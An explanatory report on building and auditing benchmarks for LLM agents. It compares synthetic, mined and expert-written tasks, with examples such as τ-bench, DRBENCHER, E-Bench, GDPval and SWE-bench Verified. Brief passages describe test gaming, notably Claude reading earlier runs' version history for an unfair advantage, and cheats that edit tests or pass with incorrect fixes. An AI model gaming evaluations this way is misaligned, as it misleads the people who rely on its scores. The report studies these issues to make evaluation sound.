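# Evaluating LLM agents with synthetic and expert-written benchmarks

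## What is an agent benchmark, and where do its tasks come from?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks, environments and graders for measuring what a language model can do with tools. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model plus the software that runs it, and it works on a task over several steps by calling tools such as a search engine, a command line or a company's order system. *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden et al., 2025) describes this software as carrying information from one model call to the next, while the agent's actions change its environment. A question-and-answer exam is a poor test of an agent because there may be dozens of acceptable ways to reach the goal, and an early mistake can ruin all the later steps. The result that matters is usually the edited file or changed database, regardless of what the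 agent writes about it.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of an agent. Companies and researchers also cite them as evidence of what agents can do.

### One run from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated online shop. In one of its 115 retail tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.

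A second language model reads this instruction and plays the customer. The agent never sees the instruction, so it has to learn the request through conversation. The environment is a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has a written shop policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database.

A run is one complete attempt at the task. In a successful run, the agent typically looks up the order and checks the policy, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. It works out that the return saves 54.04 and the exchange 41.64, tells the customer both figures, and calls the tool that files the return. The customer then ends the conversation. The grader, here a short piece of code, checks whether the database matches the single correct end state and whether the agent's messages contain both figures. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

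Neither the order of the lookups nor the wording affects the grade. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains why with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, which code can easily check. When a task ends in a report or a chart, the grader is often a person or a model applying a rubric.

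The main result is normally the pass rate, the share of runs or tasks that the grader counts as successful. Because a model's output varies, one run per task gives little information about consistency. Yao and colleagues also estimate the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(*c*,*k*)/C(*n*,*k*), the number of ways to pick *k* successful runs divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* runs. They then average the estimates over tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its estimated chance of passing a task in all eight of eight runs was only about a quarter.

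### Whose score is it?

The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory, the loop that calls the model again after each step, and the rule for stopping. The score from a run measures how well the model and harness perform together.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in their own benchmark. The agent had to download trade records page by page from a mock service that sometimes failed and sent duplicates, then clean the records and submit them. Two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a plain script with no language model got 96.8. The harness already retried failed requests, fetched the next page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, which left the model almost nothing to decide.

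Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that a score supports a claim about a model only if the harness leaves the model to make the decisions that the benchmark is supposed to measure. If it doesn't, the benchmark's makers can either hand those decisions back to the model or relabel the score as the performance of a whole system. Most cases are less stark, and experiments are needed to determine how much a harness usually adds. Still, a pass rate is incomplete if it is reported with the model's name but without the harness.

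### Synthetic, expert-written and mined tasks

A synthetic task has an instruction, answer or environment generated by a program or a model. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) starts from sequences of tool calls and automatically builds tasks around them. An expert-written task is one that someone who works in the field wrote for the benchmark. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. A mined task comes from work that people had already done for their own reasons. SWE-bench, a well-known test of programming agents, takes its tasks from GitHub issues, and *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took 912 questions from online Excel forums.

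A made-up office task shows what changes when benchmark tasks come from different sources. Suppose we want to test whether an agent can work out how much customers owe a firm in overdue invoices.

| | Synthetic | Mined | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | A program fills one sheet with 200 random invoices | A solved forum thread with a file in which half the dates are text, so the poster's formula returns zero | A credit controller's month-end file, with part-payments, credit notes and a letter granting one customer 60 days |
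| Instruction | Put the total of all invoices more than 30 days overdue in cell F2 | The poster's question, condensed from several messages | Prepare the overdue-debt schedule and list the accounts to chase |
| Correct answer | The program computes it from its own numbers | An annotator applies the formula from the reply that solved the problem | The controller builds it; a colleague solves the task separately as a check |
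| What a pass shows | The agent can filter dates and add | The agent can find out why a formula fails on messy data | The agent can decide what counts as overdue |
| Chief drawback | Tidy data and no judgement | The answer may already be on the web | Hours of skilled work for one task |

The addition is trivial in every column, but the columns differ in how much the agent has to work out before it can add. Published spreadsheet benchmarks vary in a similar way. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), which financial experts wrote, has instructions averaging 429 words and files averaging 11.8 sheets. Its forum-based predecessor averages 85.7 words and about 1.4 sheets, and SheetCopilot, a synthetic set, averages 27.9 words and about one sheet. Length is only a rough sign of realism, since a generator can easily pad an instruction. The 321 tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* took more than 1,500 hours of expert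 effort, or nearly five hours each.

Benchmarks often combine tasks from several sources. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, not all of them for agents, and found that only about a third drew on a single source of items. Even the Mei Davis task combines sources. People designed the policy and wrote the customer's instructions, but GPT-4 helped write the code that filled the shop's database.

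When models and experts both work on a benchmark's tasks, either can write the first draft. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Q-DevBench, a benchmark for laboratory agents, in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*. They chose physics papers with their datasets and had an automated pipeline draft 47 tasks, which a domain expert then reviewed. They kept these separate from 37 tasks that working experimentalists had contributed. *CXBench* (2026), which tests customer service in regulated industries, used people to extract the rules and then a model-assisted pipeline to write tasks from them. For the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), professionals drafted tasks from their own jobs. A model then audited each draft and tried the task itself, and two people reviewed the drafts that passed.

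Labels such as "synthetic" are therefore a poor guide to where tasks come from. *SpreadsheetBench 2* classes an older dataset, InstructExcel, as synthetic, but Ma and colleagues report that crowdworkers wrote its instructions by hand. It is more useful to ask who supplied the data, the instruction, the answer and the final check. Expert review at the end is less useful than expert authorship in one respect, because a reviewer can remove a bad task but may not notice the kinds of work that the generator never proposed.

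### Terms for judging a task and a score

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a pass to be meaningful. One is task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Some airline tasks in τ-bench failed this condition because they asked for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response was to leave the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks this way.

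A benchmark has outcome validity when its grader's verdict matches whether the agent did the task. The trade-data benchmark lacked this too. Its original grader checked the format of a submission and the agent's own account of it, so an invented set of records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

Other terms describe who has seen the tasks. A development set is a group of tasks whose results developers use to guide changes to an agent. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures; a shop might collect refunds that its agent got wrong and rerun them after every change. A held-out set is hidden from developers and models until someone needs a result to report. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests the building of agents for businesses, has 53 released tasks and another 53 that its makers intend to keep private. A public benchmark becomes a development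 set once a team starts tuning its agent against it, because the distinction depends on how people use the tasks.

Contamination is the exposure of a model or agent to test tasks or answers. It can happen in training, when the model learns from web pages that contain them, or during a test run. Anthropic saw the second kind in internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

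### Do the tasks represent the ability in the claim?

A benchmark that passes all these checks can still be misleading. Two hundred flawless invoice tasks would support the claim that an agent can total overdue invoices, but not the claim that it can do a credit controller's job. This is a problem of construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe traits such as personality directly. Of the benchmark papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

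Two parts of construct validity bear directly on where tasks come from. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes content validity, which is whether the tasks cover the whole domain, from ecological validity, which is whether they resemble real use. A generator prompted to vary its invoices along every dimension might cover the domain well but produce unrealistic invoices, while a single expert writing from memory could easily produce realistic ones that leave out much of the domain.

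Agent benchmarks as a group cover real-world work poorly. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped samples from 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to United States occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. A language model did the mapping, so the shares are approximate, but in a check on 90 examples the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to convenience, since benchmark makers favour fields where instructions are easy to state and results are easy to verify.

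*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes a more hopeful view. It argues that people want a reliable estimate of an ability, and that many imperfect benchmarks together can give a better estimate than any one of them. Combining benchmarks should help when their faults differ, but it cannot fill a gap they share, such as the scarcity of legal work found in Wang and colleagues' count.

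### Why one set of tasks seldom serves everyone

Developers who change a prompt want to know the same day whether the change helped, and they make such changes often. Detecting a small improvement takes many runs. If an agent passes about half the time and the runs are independent, the standard error of its pass rate over 100 runs is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or five percentage points. For a three-point improvement to reach two standard errors, the developer would need about 2,200 runs of each version, though fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Cai and colleagues made 1,850 runs to compare ten agent configurations on their 37 expert tasks, and could statistically separate only the top of the ranking from the bottom.

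A buyer or regulator reading a claim about the finished agent has different needs. They may need only one number, but it must come from tasks that resemble the work in question, have answers a competent person would accept, and were not used to tune the agent.

Each source of tasks suits one of these users better than the other. Truong and colleagues describe expert-designed datasets as high in quality but slow and expensive to make, and generated ones as quick to scale but often unrealistic, redundant or out of scope. A bigger budget for expert tasks would not entirely remove the conflict, because each time a team changes its agent in response to a result, the test becomes weaker evidence. Bean and colleagues compare this to overfitting on a validation set, the data that machine-learning researchers check repeatedly while adjusting a model. A team that develops its agent on its expert tasks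 gradually loses the ability to report a trustworthy score on them. If it sets those tasks aside, it has no results to guide its changes, and if it reports its synthetic score instead, the buyer has to trust that the generated invoices resemble the firm's.

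## How are synthetic tasks generated and checked?

A synthetic task needs a correct answer, so most generation methods start with the answer, or with actions whose result a program can record, and write the request afterwards. This makes writing a task easier than solving it, so a model can write tasks that it would often fail. If a model instead wrote a question and then solved it, the answer key would contain the model's own mistakes, and the benchmark would include only problems that the model can already solve.

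### Computing the answer first

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) uses this order to generate research questions that need both a web search and a calculation. It takes facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between things. In the paper's running example, the program finds Mount Fuji's elevation in Wikidata and picks a formula that uses elevation, here the one for air pressure at altitude, P₀e^(−Mgh/RT). P₀ is the pressure at sea level, M the molar mass of air, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the elevation, R the gas constant and T the temperature. Code computes the result, about 65 kilopascals at 3,776 metres and 15°C, before any question is written.

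A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then writes clues that describe the mountain without naming it, using two-link chains that start at the mountain in Wikidata. The program keeps a clue only if both the chain and the relevant Wikipedia article support it. Once the program has at least three clues from three different chains, the model writes the question. To answer it, an agent has to identify the mountain, look up its height and do the calculation.

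The program reruns the calculation and discards questions that are ambiguous or give away the name or the answer. The same model then attempts each remaining question ten times from memory and ten times with a browser, specialist databases and Python. A question stays in the set only if the model gets it right in fewer than half of the attempts in each round. A final filter removes near-duplicates. Each topic takes two to six hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

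Human reviewers judged 268 of the 354 surviving questions valid, or 76%. One rejected question described the Nufenen Pass in Switzerland. Wikidata places the pass in the Lepontine Alps, which it lists as bordering the Uri Alps. The draft left out the Lepontine Alps and described the pass itself as bordering the Uri Alps, so the question referred to a place that does not exist, even if the number in the answer key was right.

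Reviewers found four errors of that kind. In another 19 cases the model had invented or overstated a fact, in 24 the description was ambiguous or fitted more than one thing, and in nine the question identified the wrong thing. The largest group, 30 questions, relied on outdated or incorrect data, mostly from company accounts. Answers like these are often called correct by construction, which is accurate for the arithmetic but doesn't guarantee that the stored figure is still true or that the question describes the right thing. The 76% figure is also uncertain, because two reviewers who checked the same question agreed 76% of the time, which is not much better than chance when most questions are valid, and the paper's first author made the final decision on every question.

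The difficulty filter may increase the share of tasks with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 10 of 100 drafts have a wrong answer in the key, and that the filter discards 60 of the 90 sound drafts as too easy. It will discard hardly any of the faulty drafts, because a model's answer will rarely match the wrong answer in the key. The faulty share therefore rises from 10% to about 25%.

The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 20% of the valid questions correctly, although it identified the right entity 86% of the time. The published test setup lists no tools, and the most common failure was recalling a figure imprecisely, so the score is weak evidence of how well an agent that can look figures up would do. Lee and colleagues note that the method can generate only questions whose answer is a formula applied to stored values, which excludes questions that require weighing evidence, building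 an argument or explaining a cause.

### Recording a change in a database

When a task ends in a changed record, as much office work does, a model can make the change itself while a program saves what changed. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contains 323 tasks built this way, set in imitations of three products from the Chinese company Tencent: a mobile game, a music service and a meeting planner. A model filled each product's database one table at a time, in an order that ensures playlists refer only to songs that already exist. Scripts then repaired impossible dates and wrong totals. The three databases hold 76,317 rows in total, and every task for a product starts from the same data.

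In one music task, a user wants to add to his favourites every song he has played five or more times that isn't already there. The generator, Claude Opus 4.7, works on a temporary copy of the database, which it can search freely and process with code. It finds 38 such songs and adds them. The answer is the difference between the database before and after, which is 38 new rows. The generator then expresses the change as a request. A rewriting step replaces the details the generator learned from the database with the rule that produced them, so the request states the condition but leaves out the titles and number of songs.

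Three models (GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 again) attempt each draft with the same access as the generator, and at least two must reproduce the recorded change. If an earlier draft had asked for "the songs I play a lot", one model might have included songs with at least ten plays and another the top 20 songs, so the pipeline would have rejected it. The phrase "five or more times" gives the models an exact threshold. The pipeline also drops drafts that change nothing or need too many tool calls, and tasks that a weak model solves easily.

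The tested agent gets only the product's ordinary tools. It has to go through the listening history and then call the favourites tool 38 times, because the service can't add songs in bulk.

This validation has two gaps. Claude Opus 4.7 checks its own work, so a misreading can pass if only one other model shares it. The validators can also search the whole database, so their agreement does not show that an agent with ordinary tools could finish the task. The second gap is less worrying because the best model tested, Kimi-K3, solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Zheng and colleagues give no figures for the share of drafts that were kept, the cost of generation or any human review.

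Kimi-K3's average pass rate was 73.8%, but it passed only 58.8% of the tasks on all three attempts. It passed another 29% on some attempts but not others, even though every attempt at a task began from the same starting point. Some of the difficulty comes from the restricted tools. When the researchers let agents run code that called the same product tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 68.8% to 81.1%, and the average number of tool calls per task across models fell from about 60 to 16. Many agents in real use can run code, so the lower score partly reflects a restriction they would not face.

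The method cannot produce tasks with several acceptable outcomes, because the grader requires an exact match. In one run, an agent tidying a player's friend list set a "starred" flag on the wrong side of a friendship, then set the correct one without removing the first, and failed because of that extra change. An exact match is a reasonable requirement for a database edit, but a request to find a convenient meeting time would need a different grader. The data are also cleaner than most companies' data, because the repair scripts remove faults like the one that made the forum user's invoice formula return zero.

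### Choosing the tool calls first

Models asked for varied tasks tend to repeat themselves. Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 sequences of airline tool calls and got 56 different ones. Their method instead samples the sequences with a small statistical model, which gave 68 different ones at the same lengths. After sampling a sequence, it writes a customer request that would need those calls. They applied the method to τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench that covers airline, retail and telecom support, and produced a harder set of 278 tasks called τ^c-Bench.

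The sampler picks each tool call based on the previous two. It keeps two tables of counts, one from sequences that a language model rated plausible and one from sequences that it rated implausible. Let S⁺ and S⁻ be the smoothed frequencies with which a tool follows the previous two calls in the plausible and implausible tables, respectively. The probability of picking that tool is proportional to (S⁺/S⁻)^T, where T starts at 3 and falls towards 1 during training. Suppose that after a cancellation, sending a compensation certificate makes up 30% of next calls in the plausible table and 10% in the implausible one, while changing the flights on the cancelled booking makes up 5% and 40%. When T is 1, the ratios are 3 and 0.125, so the sampler is 24 times as likely to pick the certificate as the flight change.

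After 3,000 rounds of sampling and judging, the language model accepted 86.7% of the sampled sequences, compared with 6.7% of random ones. The program then draws 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones together and keeps the most central sequence in each group. A language model invents a customer, a reason for the calls and the database records they require. The answer is the state of the database after a program runs the calls.

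To check that a task is solvable, a verifier agent attempts it with hints. It sees the correct calls in shuffled order, with some arguments blanked out, and must get the missing arguments from the simulated customer. Keren and colleagues tested this verifier on 136 older tasks, 17 of which had known faults. Of the tasks it accepted, all the airline tasks and 97% of the retail tasks were sound, but it rejected about a fifth of the sound tasks overall.

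The researchers conclude that a task which passes is almost certainly valid, but that depends on how many drafts are faulty. Judging from the retail figures, the verifier let through about two of nine faulty tasks. If half of all drafts were faulty, the same error rates would leave about one accepted task in five faulty. Nine tasks are too few to estimate the verifier's miss rate precisely, so a manual check provides better evidence. The researchers read the 15 tasks in τ^c-Bench that no agent had solved and found all of them valid.

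A last stage makes the tasks harder without changing the correct calls. In the base version of one airline task, a customer gives his booking numbers when asked and requests the $50 certificate he is due for a delay. In the harder version, he tells the agent to find the bookings itself, insists on paying with a card that is not on file, claims a higher membership level than he has and demands $150. This stage also adds decoys to the database, such as a similar flight with no free seats. With Gemini 3 Flash as both customer and agent, the pass rate was 72% on the original airline tasks and 34% on the new ones. Generation cost about $2.50 per task and $725 in total.

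The new airline tasks are harder partly because they are longer. Their shortest successful runs took 10.6 calls on average, compared with 4.7 for the old tasks. These runs are also more varied, with 135 distinct pairs of consecutive calls, up from 41.

Because the calls are chosen first and the customer's reasons are written to fit them, the reasons can seem contrived. In the base version of one retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time claiming to have closed it by accident, because the sampled sequence contained that call three times. Viewing the list doesn't change the database, so an agent could ignore these requests and still pass. As in E-Bench, the method cannot handle tasks with several acceptable end states.

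### Chaining easy steps into a long task

*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds long tasks on a simulated desktop computer from short ones, because a model that cannot reliably complete a 40-step task can often complete six short ones in a row. A model receives an invented user profile and proposes a simple task. An agent attempts it in at most ten steps, and a verifier model checks the screenshots. If the agent completed only part of the task, another model rewrites the instruction to match what it did. A further model then proposes a follow-up task based on the current screen. The process repeats for up to six subtasks, which a summariser merges into a single request. The number of subtasks sets the difficulty level.

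The researchers compared this with asking a model to write a long task in one go. In both cases they kept only tasks that the generating agent had completed, then used them to test an agent built on GPT-5.1.

| How the model wrote the task | Generating agent completed it | GPT-5.1 agent passed it |
|---|---|---|
| In one go, easy | 64% | 60% |
| In one go, medium | 33% | 51% |
| In one go, hard | 11% | 48% |
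| One subtask | 65% | 62% |
| Three subtasks chained | 57% | 20% |
| Six subtasks chained | 52% | 14% |

When the model wrote hard tasks in one go, few were kept, and those were fairly easy. With chaining, about half of the longest tasks were kept, and they were much harder to pass. The pipeline produced more than 6,000 tasks at about $0.60 per recorded run. Xie and colleagues estimated that each task in OSWorld, the desktop benchmark whose environment the pipeline used, took 4.4 hours of human work.

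A chained task has no computed answer to check against, so a verifier model judges whether a new attempt succeeded. The recorded run shows that the task is possible. In a human check of 100 tasks, reviewers found 91% feasible and realistic and agreed with the verifier 88% of the time. The verifier also accepted 12% of deliberate near-misses, such as a file saved under a slightly wrong name. Such errors matter most when scores are low. The older model o4-mini scored 18% on single subtasks and 4% on chains of six. That 4% is two of the 50 tasks tested, so two wrongly accepted attempts could account for the whole score.

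Chaining subtasks makes tasks longer, but each subtask must still be easy enough for the generating agent, so chaining cannot produce a task whose difficulty lies in one hard step. The scores in the table are consistent with this. An agent with a 62% chance of passing each subtask would pass three in a row 24% of the time and six in a row 6% of the time. The GPT-5.1 agent's rates were 20% and 14%, so accumulated errors could explain the whole decline. The pipeline also forbids tasks that involve logging in or sending email, which excludes much ordinary computer work.

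### Giving the author better tools

To make individual steps harder, the task writer needs some ability that the tested agent lacks. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) describe DeskIF-Bench, a set of 255 tasks in six desktop programs, including Blender for 3D modelling and QGIS for mapping. They took 102 tasks from earlier benchmarks and generated the other 153. The agent that writes the tasks receives written guidance on using each program, where available. It may also build its solution with specialist code libraries, while the tested agent has to work through the program itself.

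The authoring agent starts from official tutorials and user discussions, so these tasks partly resemble mined ones. For each task, it produces an instruction, a finished reference file and a script that checks the result. In one Blender task, a chair must be turned to face a table. One tested agent turned the chair by 180 degrees and received a message that the command had succeeded, but the chair in the saved file was still 90 degrees off, so the script marked the attempt as failed.

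A task enters the benchmark only if its checking script accepts the reference file and rejects altered versions that violate the instruction. Wu and colleagues wanted to compare old and new releases of the same programs, so they also dropped tasks that at least one of those releases could not perform. They do not report the share of candidate tasks that were kept, the authoring cost or the human error rate.

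The test of the script is useful but can miss errors, because the same agent writes the instruction, the reference and the script. If the agent misunderstands the tutorial, all three will contain the same mistake. The test also shows only that the script accepts one correct file. The script might reject a good solution that differs from the reference, and the procedure doesn't check for this. The method can only check outcomes that a script can find in a saved file, so it can't assess whether a slide is persuasive or a map is easy to read.

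### Setting the difficulty

A task that every agent passes or every agent fails cannot help tell agents apart. Writing a task of intermediate difficulty is harder than writing a valid one. The best evidence for this comes from *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models as authors of training tasks. Each authoring agent received an existing task and records of six attempts at it by a fixed target model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent then had 45 minutes to write one new task that would provoke the same behaviour. The researchers repeated this twice for each of 24 original tasks in command-line work, science and business software.

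They scored each new task as gate × difficulty × quality. The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight defects, such as leaving an answer where the agent can read it or differing from the original only in its names, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. Quality depends on a hidden list of N behaviours seen in the original attempts. If the new task provokes m of them, quality is m/⌈0.6N⌉, capped at 1, so a task that provokes three of five behaviours gets full marks.

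All five authoring agents averaged below 0.20 out of 1, and the best, Kimi-K3, scored 0.184. The main problem was difficulty. Between 75% and 85% of deliveries scored zero because the target model solved them too often or never. Quality was less of a problem, averaging between 0.70 and 0.97 among tasks that met the other two conditions. Staying close to the original task is the easiest way to reach the right difficulty, but it can produce tasks that fail the gate. DeepSeek V4 Pro placed 12 of its 48 tasks in the difficulty range, more than any other author, but only five of those passed the gate.

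Six attempts give only a rough measure of how often the target model solves a task. A task it solves half the time would still fall outside the range one time in eight by chance, but such cases account for only a small part of the losses.

Kimi-K3 scored much higher, at 0.541, when it had 180 minutes. The extra time helped because an author can find out how hard a draft is only by running the target model on it, adjusting the draft and running it again. The cost per usable task hardly changed, at $11.88 with the short limit and $12.62 with the long one. Across all five authors at the short limit, it ranged from $4.81 to $27.69, not counting the target model's attempts or the judging. These figures include failures, so they are a better guide to the price of a calibrated task than the cost of a single generation run.

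The range suits training, where a model learns little from tasks that it always or never solves. Luo and colleagues think test items, by contrast, should be as hard as possible. The lower limit of one success in six attempts would also be useful in a test, because it removes impossible tasks and most of those with a wrong answer key. DRBENCHER's one-sided filter lets these tasks through.

Which questions fall within a difficulty range depends on the model that attempts them. When Lee and colleagues reran their filter, it kept 113 questions with gpt-oss-120b making the attempts and 193 with Llama 4 Maverick, and only 89 questions were in both sets. A benchmark calibrated on one model may be too easy for a later one, though its makers can run the generator again to produce new tasks.

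Calibration also means that a pass rate no longer estimates how much of the work an agent can do. The pipeline deliberately made the customers in the new airline tasks difficult, so Gemini 3 Flash's 34% pass rate on those tasks does not mean that it would fail two-thirds of an airline's actual customers. A filtered set may still rank agents correctly, but only a comparison with expert-written tasks can establish this.

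## How do experts write tasks, and what faults do audits find?

Expert-written tasks are the usual standard for judging generated ones, so it matters how people make them and how often they contain mistakes. The process is much the same across benchmarks. Benchmark developers recruit experts, who draft a task, solve it, and write the tests or rubric for grading agents' work. Other people then review the task, and agents attempt it before release.

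### Recruiting authors and drafting tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues turned away more than 90% of applicants who wanted to write tasks for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Writers needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. They based their tasks on work from their own careers. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished document, drawing or spreadsheet that the writer produced in response.

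For *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers, AI practitioners and software developers wrote 138 tasks. In one series of five tasks, the agent builds a browser version of the board game Gomoku, and each task adds features to the previous result. For every task, the experts wrote the request, a list of the files the agent must deliver, the grading criteria and a script that runs the checks.

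*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of drafting. It describes 100 programming tasks written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal. Each engineer picks a software project they know well and writes a change request for a fixed version of its code. Before building anything, the engineer submits the request and a grading plan to a reviewer. The reviewer rejects drafts that dictate how to write the code, rely only on an AI judge for grading, or pose a problem the engineer has not solved. Engineers may use AI to set up the environment, but the idea and the solution must be their own. They may not reuse a bug that someone has already fixed in public.

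The requests are short, with a median of 148 words, while the median solution changes 471 lines of code. Vrdoljak and colleagues want the difficulty to come from reasoning. For example, an agent may have to discover a project's unwritten conventions by reading its code, but a task must not depend on a fact that appears nowhere in the project.

### Solving the task and building the grader

The task author's solution shows that the task is possible and provides a first test of the grader. ExpertCrowd-SWE admits a task only if its grader gives full marks to the author's solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change that adds only a comment. For 35 tasks, the grader must also accept a different correct solution, and for 30 it must reject a cheat, such as a change that edits the project's tests. For the 65 tasks without a second correct solution, there is less evidence that the graders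 accept valid work that differs from the author's.

The experts also give each criterion *i* a weight *wᵢ*, with the weights adding up to 1. If *cᵢ* is the score on that criterion, between 0 and 1, a run normally scores Σ*wᵢcᵢ*. If the run fails a criterion that the author marked as essential, the grader caps its score at a level such as 0.6, so a run that earned 0.85 on the criteria would get 0.6. A run that breaks a basic rule, for example by changing the project's existing tests, scores zero. The cap and the zero rule lowered the scores of about one run in ten.

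Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a score of 67.3%, but only 26.6% of its runs earned full credit, so a score of this kind is not a pass rate.

Tests can't measure whether a game looks good or a report is persuasive. For visual tasks, AgencyBench uses two models as judges, one for the code and one for screenshots and recordings. Li and colleagues compared model and human scores on 50 tasks and found a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

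GDPval's grading relies mainly on professionals from the relevant occupation, who read the request and rank unlabelled work by models and humans. Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had picked winners at random. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable because graders weigh style and presentation as well as accuracy, but it makes a single expert's verdict weak evidence about a single task.

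### Review and trial runs

A separate panel of four experts reviewed every AgencyBench task for accuracy and difficulty and checked that its environment worked. Any objection sent the task back for revision, and only tasks that all four approved entered the benchmark. GDPval's tasks each went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that the task met the project's rules, then someone from the occupation judged whether it was typical of the work and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given. A third reviewer worked with the task's author until the task was good enough.

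Even under a strict rule of unanimous approval, four people can read the same request and all fill a gap in it without noticing. Having someone do the task is a better check. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of consulting, banking and legal work, experts completed 96 of the tasks from scratch, none of which they had written or reviewed. This exposed a minor problem in 10% of the tasks, which the makers fixed before looking for similar problems in the rest. It also showed that the estimated working times were about a quarter too long, at 1.70 hours against an actual 1.37.

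Trial runs by agents find other faults. ExpertCrowd-SWE requires five runs of each task with a strong model, and an investigation if every run scores zero, because a broken grader gives the same result as a very hard task. When a leading model fails every one of many attempts, Anthropic considers a broken task the more likely explanation. Checks for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a community benchmark of command-line work, also included running the reference solution and an agent that tried to cheat.

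### What the work costs

Few benchmark makers publish how long a task takes to write. One of the better figures is for *SpreadsheetBench 2*, at nearly five hours per task. Bercovich (2026), who has reviewed for Terminal-Bench, reports in *Good Benchmarks* that some tasks took months of exchanges and well over 40 hours of work by the author and reviewer.

Other published figures cover the cost of doing a task, which is only part of the cost of writing one. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an average task in GDPval's public set would take a professional 6.7 hours, worth $361 at median wages. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, puts the time to produce one correct answer at about three hours, or $45 at $15 an hour. Even these partial costs exceed Luo and colleagues' model costs of $5 to $28 per usable synthetic task.

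Human grading must be repeated for every new model. In the main GDPval comparison, each model attempted 220 tasks three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average. Graders could rank several models' work in one sitting, but grading still takes too long for a development team to use it daily.

### When experts only filter mined tasks

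Mining tasks from existing projects avoids most of the writing. SWE-bench pairs a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or feature request, with the tests that came with the project's own fix. OpenAI released a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, after having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. The engineers could reject bad problems, but the tests for the rest still came from the original projects.

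OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. Of the 138 problems, 59.4% had material faults, including 35.5% whose tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions, and another 18.8% whose tests checked for behaviour that the problem description had not requested.

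One of the strict cases concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The issue is a request to include type hints in the diagrams. Type hints are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developer who fixed the issue happened to write a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, even though that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that adds type hints with a function of any other name fails before the tests check any diagrams.

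The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI selected them because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs, and faulty problems are more common among those that a model often fails. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because o3 would pass problems whose tests are too lenient, which would keep them out of the audit. Zhu and colleagues cite a separate study in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems with incorrect fixes.

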